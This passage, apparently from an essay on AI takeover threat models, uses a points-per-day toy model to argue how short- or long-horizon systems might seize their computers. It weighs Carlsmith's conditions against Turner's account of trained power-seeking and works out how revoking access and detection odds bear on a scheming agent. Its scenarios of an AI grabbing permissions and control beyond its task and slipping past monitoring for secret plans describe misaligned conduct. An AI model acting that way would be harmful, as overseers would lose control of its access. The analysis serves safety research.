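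Suppose each episode lasts a day and the system tries to maximize a score measured in points. Ordinary work earns 10 points a day. Secretly preparing today would lower that day's score by 1 point but let the system seize its computers on day 30, when it could give itself 100 points.

| What the system counts | Prepares today? | Seizes the computers on day 30 if it can? |
|---|---|---|
| Points over the whole month | Yes, because it loses 1 point and later gains 90 | Yes |
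| Points for the current day only | No, because it loses 1 point and gains nothing that day | Yes, because 100 is more than 10 |

Edelman is right about the first system but wrong about the second. In the first, the value of acting today includes the future gain, as in the Bellman equation, so an accurate predictor would prepare. The second could predict on day 1 exactly what it will do on day 30 and still have no reason to help bring it about.

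His objection also assumes that the opening is predictable. A system that counts points over the whole month won't prepare for an opening it can't foresee, but it may recognize the opening when only one step away from it. If distant events are mostly unpredictable, as Barak and Edelman describe, this should happen often.

The scenario still requires that the system end up with a goal its developers didn't intend, that its ordinary work lead to a chance to seize control, and that the whole seizure fit into a single episode. If taking over the computers takes a week, a system that counts only today's points won't start unless the points from the first day alone make it worthwhile. A short episode therefore limits how large an opportunity the system can use, even though it doesn't stop the system from reaching one.

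This is only partly drift. The system's written plans may include a bigger company with more computers, because human experts would plan for that. The system reaches the strong position through the company's plan, but nobody planned how it uses that position.

### Power as a means and power as a habit

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out conditions under which an AI would seek to take over, including the ability to plan and a long enough time horizon. The horizon matters because a system whose goals cover only the next ten minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a year.

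The system in the table shows that Carlsmith's conditions may be less demanding than they sound. Once the system has broad access, its planning and its horizon only have to cover the last day, because the company's growth provided that access over the previous 29. The conditions can therefore rule out a system as a threat while it is weak but not later, even though nothing inside the system has changed.

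Alex Turner, who led the work on POWER described earlier, argues that training can reinforce power-seeking for its own sake. Suppose an agent is trained to repair servers, order parts and write reports, and in most of its successful attempts it gets wider permissions early on. It may then learn to collect permissions in general, even on tasks where they are useless. Turner predicts that agents will seek power in this way without it being part of a larger plan.

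Carlsmith's condition about time matters less for this kind of agent. Suppose gaining some extra access loses an agent 1 point now but will bring it 100 points in 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, that future benefit is worth only about 0.5 points today, so an agent that wants access purely as a means doesn't take it. If training has made access worth 2 points in itself, the agent takes it immediately, without needing to consider the future.

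The two accounts predict different behavior in a simple test. Researchers could give an agent a task that it can clearly finish with the access it has, and make further access easy to get. An agent that wants access only to finish the task should ignore the extra access, while Turner's agent should take it. The result would be hard to interpret if the agent had misjudged the task or had learned that extra access is usually useful.

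The paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goal from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Both systems above show why this distinction matters. The one that counts only today's points does nothing to get power, even though power would be extremely useful to it on day 30. Turner's agent pursues permissions it has no use for. To predict whether a particular AI will seek power, we need to know what its training reinforced and how far ahead it counts results.

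### When other people push back

Drift works best when an agent keeps what it gains. If an agent gains one unit of access per task and its operators revoke 10 percent of its access between tasks, its access levels off at 10 units, however long it runs. If it instead gains 7 percent of its existing access per task, the same revocation rate shrinks its access by almost 4 percent each time. Revoking everything after each task would make Turner's agent start over each time, and would also weaken the argument that resources accumulate in a chaotic world.

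It would do less about the system that works for the company, because that system's gains belong to the company. The managers wanted more customers, more computers and wider automation, and have no reason to give them up.

Detection is a serious problem for a schemer with a long plan. If operators have a 5 percent chance of noticing each suspicious step, an agent that needs 20 such steps escapes notice only 36 percent of the time. A short-sighted agent takes small openings as soon as they benefit it, so it will tend to reveal itself while it is still weak, unless the first opening it meets is a large one. Before then, however, an inspector reading its reasoning would find no plot because it has none. The system in the table could pass monitoring for secret plans every day until day 30, so its operators would also have to track what it could do with the access it has.

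Resistance is hardest on an agent that can't look ahead, because each thing it takes may prompt people to tighten security, and it won't have planned for that. Barak and Edelman's argument relies on people having their own AI systems to resist with. One critic worried that those systems might join the other side. Edelman asked whether this assumed that the defending systems had long-term goals, and the critic said it did. Defenders with short-term goals could still fail together, without any agreement between them, if the same opportunity benefited all of them at once.
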